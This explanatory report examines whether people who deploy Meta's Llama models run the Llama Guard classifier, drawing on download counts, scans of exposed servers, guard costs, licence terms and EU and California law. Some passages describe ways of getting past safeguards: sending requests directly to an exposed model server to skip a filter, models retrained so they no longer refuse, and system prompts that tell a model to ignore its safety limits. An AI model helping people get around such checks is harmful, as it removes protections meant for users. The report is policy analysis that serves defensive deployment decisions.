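The instruct model's refusals come from the same weights as its other answers, so they remain when a deployer leaves out the classifiers. System prompts are separate from the weights, and the *Meta Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, concludes that Llama 4 seems to have none built in.

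The refusals in a home user's copy may also differ from those that Meta tested. According to the model card that Microsoft reproduces, Meta ran all its reported Llama 4 evaluations on weights stored as 16-bit numbers. Many people run compressed copies, which store each number less precisely so that the model fits on ordinary hardware. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, examined public servers running Llama and other open-weight models. Of the compression formats it recorded, 72% were 4-bit. A deployer who uses such a copy has to retest its refusals to know whether they still hold.

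### Which systems run a guard by default

Meta's reference implementations include Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield by default, so developers who build on them have these safeguards unless they remove them. With most other ways of running Llama, developers have to add the safeguards themselves.

| Way of running Llama | Guard by default |
|---|---|
| Meta's reference implementations | Yes |
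| Meta AI, as Meta described it in April 2024 | Yes, on prompts and replies |
| Weights from Hugging Face | No |
| Ollama | No; Llama Guard 3 is a separate download |
| Commercial hosts such as Cloudflare and DeepInfra | Llama Guard is a separate model; the host may have other filters |

Ollama is a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on the user's computer. One short command downloads Llama 3.1 and opens a chat with it. To add a guard, the user must also download Llama Guard 3 and write software that sends it each message and acts on its verdict.

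*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the functions that 13 programs for running models locally offer to other software. Six had a function for moderation checks. Ollama and llama.cpp, another widely used program for running compressed models, had none. Even where the function exists, a developer's software may have to call it for each message, so chats can still go unfiltered.

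Commercial hosts run the model on their own machines and charge by the token. Cloudflare lists Llama Guard 3 8B as a separate model, and its sample code sends a question to the classifier without connecting it to a chat model. DeepInfra also sells access to Llama Guard 4 separately, and Microsoft's catalogue has a separate entry for Llama Guard 3 1B. A customer who pays only for a Llama chat model therefore shouldn't assume that Llama Guard is checking its replies.

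A host could still run its own filter. Microsoft, for example, has a content-filtering service. The same Llama weights may therefore be filtered at one host but not another, so a deployer who changes hosts could lose a filter without changing any code.

### Meta's assistant compared with three other deployers

Meta AI is an example of a full system around Llama. In April 2024, Meta gave the assistant extra training using reward models for safety and helpfulness. Meta said that classifiers filtered the assistant's prompts and replies, but did not say whether Llama Guard was one of them. It also used language models built specifically to help catch violations. Meta tested the whole system with adversarial prompts and tried the assistant where people would use it, such as in feeds, chats and search. Users could report bad replies, and Meta used the reports in later training.

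Stanford CRFM, citing Meta, reported that a billion people use Meta AI each month. It also found that Meta doesn't disclose how its own products defend against adversarial attacks. Outsiders therefore know that Meta AI had filters in 2024, but not how many harmful replies the filters stopped or how many harmless ones they blocked.

A hobbyist, a small companion-chat service and a bank that all run Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a guard have the same trained refusals. On OR-Bench, this model refused 91% of the harmful prompts, including all the hateful ones. The larger 70B version refused prompts about sexual content and deception much less often than prompts about self-harm, but this is only a rough guide to the 8B model, which accepts fewer harmful prompts overall.

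**The hobbyist** runs the model on a laptop and is its only user. If the hobbyist asks for a racist joke or a way to hurt a neighbour, the model will probably refuse. It is more likely to write a message that tricks a relative into sending money, especially if the hobbyist says it is for a novel. Llama Guard would have given that message a second check under its category for non-violent crimes.

Leaving out Llama Guard makes little difference to what a hobbyist determined to write a scam can do, because that person could switch it off anyway. It matters more if the hobbyist shares their laptop with a child, or is going through a crisis and asks the model about suicide.

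**The companion-chat service** faces more risk without a guard. Its users may talk to the same character for months, often about sex, loneliness or self-harm. The chat model alone will usually refuse to encourage suicide, but its refusals seem weakest on sexual content, which matters a great deal if some users are under 18. Without a guard, the service has no second check on sexual content, child sexual exploitation or self-harm.

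OR-Bench uses single prompts, so it can't show whether the refusals hold up over months of conversation with a model told to play a devoted partner. Adding a guard wouldn't solve all the service's problems either. If the character urges a lonely user to stop seeing friends, the reply doesn't clearly fit any of Llama Guard's default categories, so the service would have to write its own category.

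Suppose a bank uses the model to answer customers' questions about accounts and loans. On its own, the model will refuse many explicit requests for help with fraud. Leaving out the guard removes the second check on those requests, on replies that reveal private information, and on financial advice. The bank might want to switch off the financial advice check anyway, so that the guard doesn't block answers about loans.

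The bank probably has other controls even if it doesn't use Llama Guard. It knows who its customers are, can limit the assistant to approved subjects, and may have bought a filter from another company. It can also prevent the assistant from accessing any account except the customer's own, which protects private information better than a classifier that reads the reply afterwards. The companion service is less likely to have such alternatives, and its conversations are harder to limit to approved subjects.

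### How often deployers leave the guard out

Meta can't tell from its own records whether developers who download its models run a guard. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that once a model has been downloaded, Meta has no access to what goes in or comes out unless someone sends it the text. Stanford CRFM found that Meta also doesn't disclose how much people use Llama or which outside products use it most. No published survey appears to have asked Llama developers whether they run a guard.

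Download counts offer a clue to how often deployers leave the classifiers out. In May 2026, Ollama's model library showed 114.1 million downloads for Llama 3.1 and 934,800 for Llama Guard 3. Together, the main Llama chat models from Llama 2 to Llama 4 had about 223 million downloads, or roughly 239 for each download of Llama Guard 3.

That ratio doesn't measure the share of deployers who use a guard. A company may download Llama Guard once and use it with several chat models, while a hobbyist may download the same chat model repeatedly. Developers can also get the guard from Hugging Face or pay a host to run it, and neither adds to Ollama's count.

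Even the 934,800 may overstate interest in the guard. A March 2025 copy of Ollama's *Llama Guard 3* page showed only 30,600 downloads, so the count rose about thirtyfold in 14 months. But more than 30 other models in the library also had between 800,000 and 1 million downloads in May 2026, including WizardMath, an old model for mathematics problems (937,100), and Samantha, a companion model (930,500). Such different models are unlikely to have attracted almost the same number of users. Automated programs that download the whole library would produce this pattern, and they could account for most of Llama Guard's downloads.

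The ratio is similar for recent downloads. By June 2026, Llama 3.1's download count had reached 116.5 million, according to Ollama's *llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K* page. Llama Guard's page, which carries Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, showed 945,700. Since the earlier counts, the chat model had gained about 2.4 million downloads and the guard about 10,900, or roughly 220 to one. This comparison excludes automated downloads made before the earlier counts, but not those made since.

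Ollama's library also includes a Llama 2 model that two developers altered to remove its refusals, which is different from leaving out a guard. The model had 2.6 million downloads.

Studies of publicly reachable servers come closer to showing what people run. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but a common way of installing it, or a single changed setting, can open it to the internet. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for such servers every day for a year, until February 2026. They found servers at 152,137 internet addresses in total and at 16,059 on the last day. They also retrieved each server's list of installed models.

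The ten most common models included four versions of Llama but no guard model. The tenth appeared about 307,000 times in roughly 4.8 million daily records of servers, so any single version of Llama Guard must have appeared in fewer than about 6.4% of the records. The true figure could be far lower, since the servers listed more than 26,000 different models over the year.

The same data also show why Llama deployments are hard to count. Xu and colleagues found that 46% of the listed models belonged to a family labelled "llama", but the four Llama versions in the top ten models made up only 11% of the listings. SmolLM2, a small model from another developer, was the most common model, yet the ten largest families don't include one for SmolLM2. The "llama" label probably describes a model's design and so includes models that Meta didn't make. SentinelLABS also ranked Llama first among model families,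 and its ranking may have the same problem.

These scans miss any guard that runs somewhere other than the chat model's server, such as on a separate server or with a paid host. They also cover only servers that their owners left open, often by mistake. A bank that keeps its model behind a firewall wouldn't appear in them, and it is probably more careful about filters too.

An open server can also let people bypass a guard that its owner installed. If a website sends each message to Llama Guard before passing it to the chat model, someone who finds the model's own address can avoid the filter by sending messages there directly. Hou and colleagues sent text-generation requests without a password to a sample of 384 Ollama servers, and 57% responded.

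None of these studies tested for a safety filter. Xu and colleagues sent no prompts, to limit the effect on other people's machines. In an earlier scan, *Ollama Drama*, Censys found about 10,600 open servers and asked each model what its purpose was and what instructions it had. About 1,500 answered at least one question, but neither question would trigger a safety filter. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers with standard prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety limits, about 0.1% of the 175,108 it recorded. The true number is probably higher, because SentinelLABS could read only some of the prompts.

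No one appears to have measured the most important result either, which is how many more harmful replies reach real users when a deployer leaves out the guard. Meta's tests of Llama 3 measured the change in the violation rate on chosen prompts, but the effect on a product also depends on how often its users ask for something harmful and how they word it.

### What a guard costs beside a small chat model

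Memory is the most obvious reason to leave out a guard. A model with *N* billion parameters, stored at *b* bits each, needs about this much memory for its weights:

$$\text{memory in gigabytes} = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

An 8-billion-parameter guard needs 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama, in a common 4-bit format, takes 4.9 GB, or about 4.9 bits per parameter. It uses more than 4 bits because the format stores some extra information and keeps parts of the model at higher precision. Meta built Llama Guard 3 8B from that model, so it should take about the same space. NVIDIA describes Llama Guard 4 as a dense model with 12 billion parameters, which means that it uses all of them for every token.

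| Model | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model with 3 billion parameters | 6 GB | 1.8 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16 GB | 4.9 GB |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 GB | 7.3 GB |

The compressed chat model fits easily on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Adding the 8B guard brings the total to 6.7 GB, which leaves little room for the text the models are working on. Adding Llama Guard 4 instead brings it to 9.1 GB, which is too much. The computer could load the chat model and the guard in turn, but the user would have to wait each time it switched.

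The 438 MB version of Llama Guard 3 1B largely solves the memory problem, but the 1B model's accuracy varied widely between independent tests. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which classifiers that use older and smaller kinds of language model are fast but have trouble with complex contexts and disguised requests.

A guard also adds computation. The work needed to process a token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. Suppose a user writes 200 tokens, the 3B chat model replies with 300, and the guard's policy and instructions take up another 300. The chat model processes 500 tokens. The guard reads 500 tokens to check the question and 800 to check the reply, because the second check includes both. With the 8B guard, the ratio of the guard's work to the chat model's is:

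$$\frac{8 \times (500 + 800)}{3 \times 500} \approx 6.9$$

The 8B guard uses about seven times as much computation as the model it protects, and Llama Guard 4 uses about ten times as much. Checking only the reply reduces the 8B guard's figure to about four. A longer policy increases the computation, and Meta's prompt format lets developers either list the category names or add a full description of each.

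The burden is proportionally smaller with a large chat model. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion for each token. Llama Guard 4 would add only about 11% to its memory and, in the same example, require less than twice as much computation as Scout. The relative burden is therefore greatest for people who chose a small model because they couldn't run a large one. SentinelLABS found that models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common on public servers, followed closely by smaller ones.

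A guard adds less delay than the amount of work suggests, because it can read many tokens at once and writes only a few. The larger delay comes from waiting for the chat model to finish. If the chat model writes 30 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes ten seconds. The user could start reading almost immediately without an output filter, but a filter that checks the whole reply has to hold it back until the check is done. The software could check the reply in pieces instead, but the guard would then have to classify each piece without the text that follows.

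Deployers who pay a host to run the guard spend little per message, but the cost can add up. Cloudflare charges $0.484 for each million tokens that Llama Guard 3 8B reads, and DeepInfra charges $0.18 per million for Llama Guard 4. In the example above, the guard reads 1,300 tokens for each exchange. If the companion service had 10,000 users who each sent 50 messages a day, the checks would cost about $315 a day at Cloudflare and $117 at DeepInfra.

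Long conversations cost more to check. If the service includes 3,000 tokens of earlier conversation in each of the two checks for context, the guard processes 7,300 tokens per exchange, and the daily cost rises to about $1,770 at Cloudflare and $660 at DeepInfra. A small company could reduce this by checking only replies or sending less of the conversation, but the guard might then miss a threat that builds up over many messages.

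Besides the expense of running them, the classifiers raise false alarms. For the companion service, each one replaces part of a personal conversation with a stock message, and some users may leave as a result. The bank can send a blocked customer to a member of staff. The hobbyist gets an unhelpful answer on their own computer, where the guard takes up several gigabytes of memory and mostly protects other people.

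## Who is responsible for a safeguard that can be left out

A guard costs the deployer money and often protects other people, so some deployers will run one only if required to. Meta recommends Llama Guard in its documentation, but the terms for Llama 4 don't require a guard, and Meta has no technical way to stop deployers from leaving it out. The licence and the law put most of the responsibility for a finished product on the company that offers it. Meta is responsible for what it trains into the weights and for the decision to publish them, a decision that matters more than any filter for the most severe harms.

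### What the Llama 4 terms say about guards

A model's maker can recommend a safeguard, require it by contract, or make it impossible to remove. Once Meta releases the weights, it can do only the first two.

| Document | Binding on the deployer | What it says about guards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Community License | Yes | Doesn't require one |
| Acceptable Use Policy | Yes | Doesn't require one, but forbids removing safety measures |
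| Model card | No | Developers should add protections such as Llama Guard |
| Developer Use Guide | No | Developers should filter all inputs and outputs |

Meta says in its FAQ that the models are "subject to" the licence and the use policy, but that developers "should also take advantage of" the guide. Meta sets firm requirements on other matters. A company that builds a product on Llama must prominently display the words "Built with Llama", and one that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence.

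Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is mostly a list of forbidden uses, such as fraud, weapons development and operating critical infrastructure. It also forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who downloads only the chat model hasn't removed Llama Guard, because it was never part of the download. The clause applies much more clearly to someone who retrains the model to stop refusing requests. A developer who starts from Meta's reference software and switches off the guard is harder to classify, since Meta tells developers to choose which categories to enforce.

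The policy also requires deployers to tell users about any known dangers of their system. If a companion-chat service knows that its characters sometimes encourage self-harm, it must warn users. But a service that never tests its characters may not know of any dangers, so the requirement is weakest for deployers who have done the least testing.

The policy withholds the licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union (EU). Llama Guard 4 also accepts images. If it counts as one of those models, a company based in the EU can't use it under the licence, though the text-only Llama Guard 3 8B would still be available.

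The licence also offers the model without warranties, leaves the licensee to decide whether a use is appropriate, and requires the licensee to cover other people's claims against Meta over that use. If a user's family sued both Meta and the companion service, Meta could ask the service to pay its costs. This clause doesn't stop the family from suing Meta, and Meta would recover little if the service had no money.

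### Whether Meta enforces its terms

Stanford CRFM found that Meta does not disclose how, or how often, it enforces the use policy. It also found no published process for reporting misuse of the model. Meta may enforce the policy privately, but outsiders have no figures for judging its enforcement.

Meta gives an email address for reporting violations, and it depends on these reports because it can't see the output of a downloaded model. If it learns of a breach, it can end the licence, sue, or ask a hosting company to remove a copy. Meta sent takedown requests in March 2023, after someone leaked the weights of the first Llama. Hugging Face removed copies and GitHub removed a download script, but the weights had already spread through file sharing.

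A later case shows the same limit. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its policy forbids such use, but the researchers already had the weights.

A requirement to run a guard would be just as hard to police, but it would still affect companies that have lawyers and could lose customers. A bank that signed a licence requiring a filter would probably install one, even if Meta never checked.

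### Meta's case for leaving the choice to deployers

Meta argues that deployers know their users and need different policies, which is a reason against a strict requirement. If the licence obliged everyone to run Llama Guard 4 with its default categories, a clinic couldn't switch off the specialised advice category, and a company with a more accurate guard would have to run Llama Guard 4 as well.

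A looser clause could require the deployer to run some filter that suits the product. The deployer would still choose the filter, as it does now, but running none would break the contract. Meta's point that users differ is therefore a good argument against imposing one policy on everyone, but a weaker one against requiring some protection in products for the public.

Separate tools also help people who don't use Llama. The Llama 4 model card recommends Meta's protections for other companies' language models too, and a small company can use Llama Guard with a Mistral model or a closed one. If Meta had found a way to make the guard inseparable from Llama, those developers couldn't use it. Publishing the guard has also let outsiders test it, and Karne and others found weaknesses that don't appear in Meta's own results.

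Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a broader argument for wide access in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety and objects to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. If a few companies kept every capable model behind their own filters, they would decide what everyone else could ask. That is a serious concern about who controls AI, but it isn't a reason to let a company offer teenagers a chatbot without a filter.

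### Why critics look past the filter

Fortune (2025) reports the worry that openly releasing powerful models could help bad actors with misinformation, cyberattacks or biological threats. A guard classifier does little to prevent this, because an attacker who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

The model's own refusals are a better obstacle, but someone with the weights can train them away and share the result, as happened with the altered Llama 2 on Ollama.

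If users can remove both the model's refusals and the filter, the maker has two main options left. It can leave dangerous technical material out of the training data, so that even a model without refusals is less useful to an attacker, and it can keep the weights private. Critics therefore see little value in a recommended filter for preventing harms on the scale of a biological attack, however accurate the filter is.

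This argument applies to people who control the model, not to a dishonest customer of an honest company. If a bank runs a guard on its assistant, a customer who asks for help with fraud can't switch the guard off and has to get past it. Critics of open release can therefore want more deployers to run guards without contradicting themselves.

Meta's own practice partly supports the critics. Alexandr Wang of Meta gave security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Fortune also notes a commercial motive for closing models, since rivals can copy an open one, so the decision doesn't prove that Meta agrees with the critics about safety.

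### How much risk a new release adds

Defenders of open release reply that withholding a new model prevents very little if attackers can already get an equally capable one. On this view, a release should be judged by its added risk, meaning how much more attackers can do with the new model than without it.

Meta used this reasoning for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model it released in August 2026. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* compares it with two models of similar size and with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China. Four of the six tests appear here. A higher score means the model has more knowledge that could be misused.

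| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| WMDP (biology) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| WMDP (chemistry) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six tests, and Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. Meta also ran tests based on the obstacles that real attackers face, and rated the risk moderate or lower.

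The comparison with Kimi K3 is less reassuring than it looks, because Meta designed Glimmer to run on a home computer. An attacker who can't run a much larger model may still be able to run Glimmer. Among the three models of similar size, Glimmer scored highest on two of the six tests, though its lead on the biology test was under one percentage point.

Added risk can also accumulate. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with today's models, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth. The next release adds only 0.1 percentage points, which may look acceptable. After ten releases, the chance is:

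$$1\% \times 1.1^{10} \approx 2.6\%$$

Each maker could truthfully say that its own model added little risk. A fixed limit on acceptable risk would avoid this problem, but a maker that stopped at the limit would achieve little if its competitors went past it.

Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario and compares it with similar models. Meta first assesses the model without its safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains with them in place. The second assessment is less dependable for open-weight models, because an attacker can undo safeguards that would hold on Meta's servers.

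The framework covers only catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It doesn't cover a companion character that encourages one user's self-harm. Meta says it has other processes for such risks. For developers, Llama Guard is the tool meant to catch them.

### A careless company and a deliberate scammer

Suppose the companion-chat service leaves out the guard because its two founders are busy and the model seemed polite when they tried it. Meta is right that the founders are best placed to know their users, but they haven't used that knowledge. A recommendation in a model card won't help if they never read it. A contract requirement might help, and a guard that was on by default would probably help more, since the founders would have to make an effort to remove it.

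The critics' argument has little force here, because the founders have nothing against a filter and Llama Guard could stop some of the harmful replies their model writes. It is also a poor excuse to say that leaving the filter out adds little risk because users could find an unfiltered chatbot elsewhere. The service can still protect the people who use it.

Suppose a criminal group downloads the same model to write messages that trick people into sending money. The group knows its targets well, so the argument that deployers know best offers no protection. The group won't follow a recommendation or a licence clause, and it will turn off a guard that is on by default. In this case, the critics are right that the weights and the release decision are what count.

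But the case against releasing the model is weak if the group could write the same messages with last year's open models. It would be stronger against a new model that could hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once, if no available model could do that.

A commercial host that runs Llama for its customers can switch on a filter for the busy founders and close the criminals' account. The criminals could then move to their own machines, but they would have to pay for hardware and set it up. Requirements on hosts would therefore affect some people whom a licence clause can't.

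### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models and on the companies that build systems with them. The maker must document the model and give information to those companies. Article 53 exempts open-source models from some of this paperwork. But Kitson explains that if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its maker must meet all the requirements, whatever the model's licence. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) places the cutoff for the exemption exactly at frontier models.

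The Act presumes systemic risk when a maker uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. With Meta's token count of about 40 trillion, the result for Llama 4 Scout is:

$$6 \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \times (40 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.1 \times 10^{24}$$

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above the EU threshold |
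|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No |

The older 405B model is more likely to carry the heavier duties than either Llama 4 model. The figure for Maverick may be too low, because Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of a larger model. The Act gives makers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

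The maker of a systemic-risk model has to assess and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require it to supply a content filter. According to Kitson, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. Meta has refused to sign the voluntary code that accompanies these rules, so it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Act, a company that puts its own name on an AI system is that system's provider, even if somebody else made the model inside. The companion service would therefore be a provider, and would have to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. It also couldn't exploit a user's age to manipulate them in a way likely to cause significant harm. If the bank used Llama to assess whether people can repay loans, the system would count as high-risk. The bank would then need human oversight and, if it built the system, a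 process for managing risks.

None of these rules names a guard classifier. A provider could use one as evidence that it took reasonable care, but how much protection a product needs depends on what it does.

### Duties under California law

California regulates makers and deployers under separate laws. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. By the estimates above, no released Llama model reaches the training threshold. The law may cover newer Meta models, but it doesn't require Meta to include a filter for everyday harms.

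SB 243, which the state passed in 2025, comes much closer to requiring a guard. It applies to companies that offer companion chatbots, whoever made the underlying model. They must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user to take breaks. People harmed by a violation can sue.

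A Californian companion service that ran Llama without a self-harm safeguard would be taking a legal risk, even though Meta's licence allows it. Installing Llama Guard would help it meet part of its legal duty. But since 2024 the default self-harm category has allowed supportive replies that don't mention a crisis service, so the company would have to add the referral itself.

Under the two laws, Meta's duties concern catastrophic risks from its largest models, while the companion service's duties concern the people who use it. A hobbyist who runs Llama alone on a laptop has no duties under either law.

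### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta hasn't released a new Llama chat model since April 2025. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* presented the first model in a new family. Meta has since released the weights of two Muse models while keeping others closed.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, Apache 2.0 licence |
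| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, Muse Model License |

Muse Glimmer comes with fewer conditions than Llama 4. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, so it doesn't prohibit removing safety measures. In the model card, Meta "strongly" recommends additional guardrails but doesn't require them. Meta also says the model isn't intended for people under 18, and that deployers are responsible for assessing and reducing the risks if minors may use their systems.

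Meta's release of Glimmer includes compressed weights, a component for reading images and a small model that speeds up replies, but no guard. Glimmer's safeguards are in the weights. Meta trained the model on examples of safe behaviour, then penalised violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. In a test of attacks on agents, 28.4% succeeded against Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Gemma and 40.3% against Qwen. Meta advises developers to have a person confirm any action that can't be undone.

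The Glimmer card reuses much of the safety wording from the Llama 4 card but leaves out which safeguards Meta used in testing. For Llama 4, Meta said it had tested the chat model together with Llama Guard 3. For Glimmer, it says only that it tested the model with "those safeguards" on prompts and replies. A developer who wants the protection Meta tested can't tell from the card which filter to install.

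Muse Spark is a clearer example of how a release can leave safeguards behind. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the model probably reached the "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards. Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in Meta AI, where it could apply several layers of protection on its own servers.

Six months later, Meta published the weights of a newer version. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2 and describes support for training it further. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own considerations. The company reports strong safeguards and says the model met the company's thresholds for release.

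The extra training is a sensible response because its effects are part of the weights and remain when someone else runs the model. But Meta didn't say in the announcement how much of that effect would survive if someone trained the model to stop refusing. Meta promised a full evaluation report, which wasn't ready on the day of release. Under its framework, Meta updates its risk report when it opens a previously closed model, so the updated risk report should explain what replaced the protections on Meta's servers.

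European law may also treat the two open models differently. Glimmer should qualify for the open-source exemption because it has an Apache licence. Muse Spark Open has commercial restrictions, so it may not qualify, although Kitson's article links its release to the exemption. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross the systemic-risk threshold if it was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used for Scout. The announcement doesn't give the number of training tokens.

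Meta still offers the Llama tools. In August 2026, its developer site listed Llama 4 for download, and the safety section consisted of Llama Protections, the Llama Defenders Program and the Developer Use Guide. Meta doesn't say there whether it still updates Llama Guard, whose newest version is Llama Guard 4, from April 2025. Developers can use it to screen Muse Glimmer's inputs and outputs, as they can with any chat model, but they will have to test the combination themselves.
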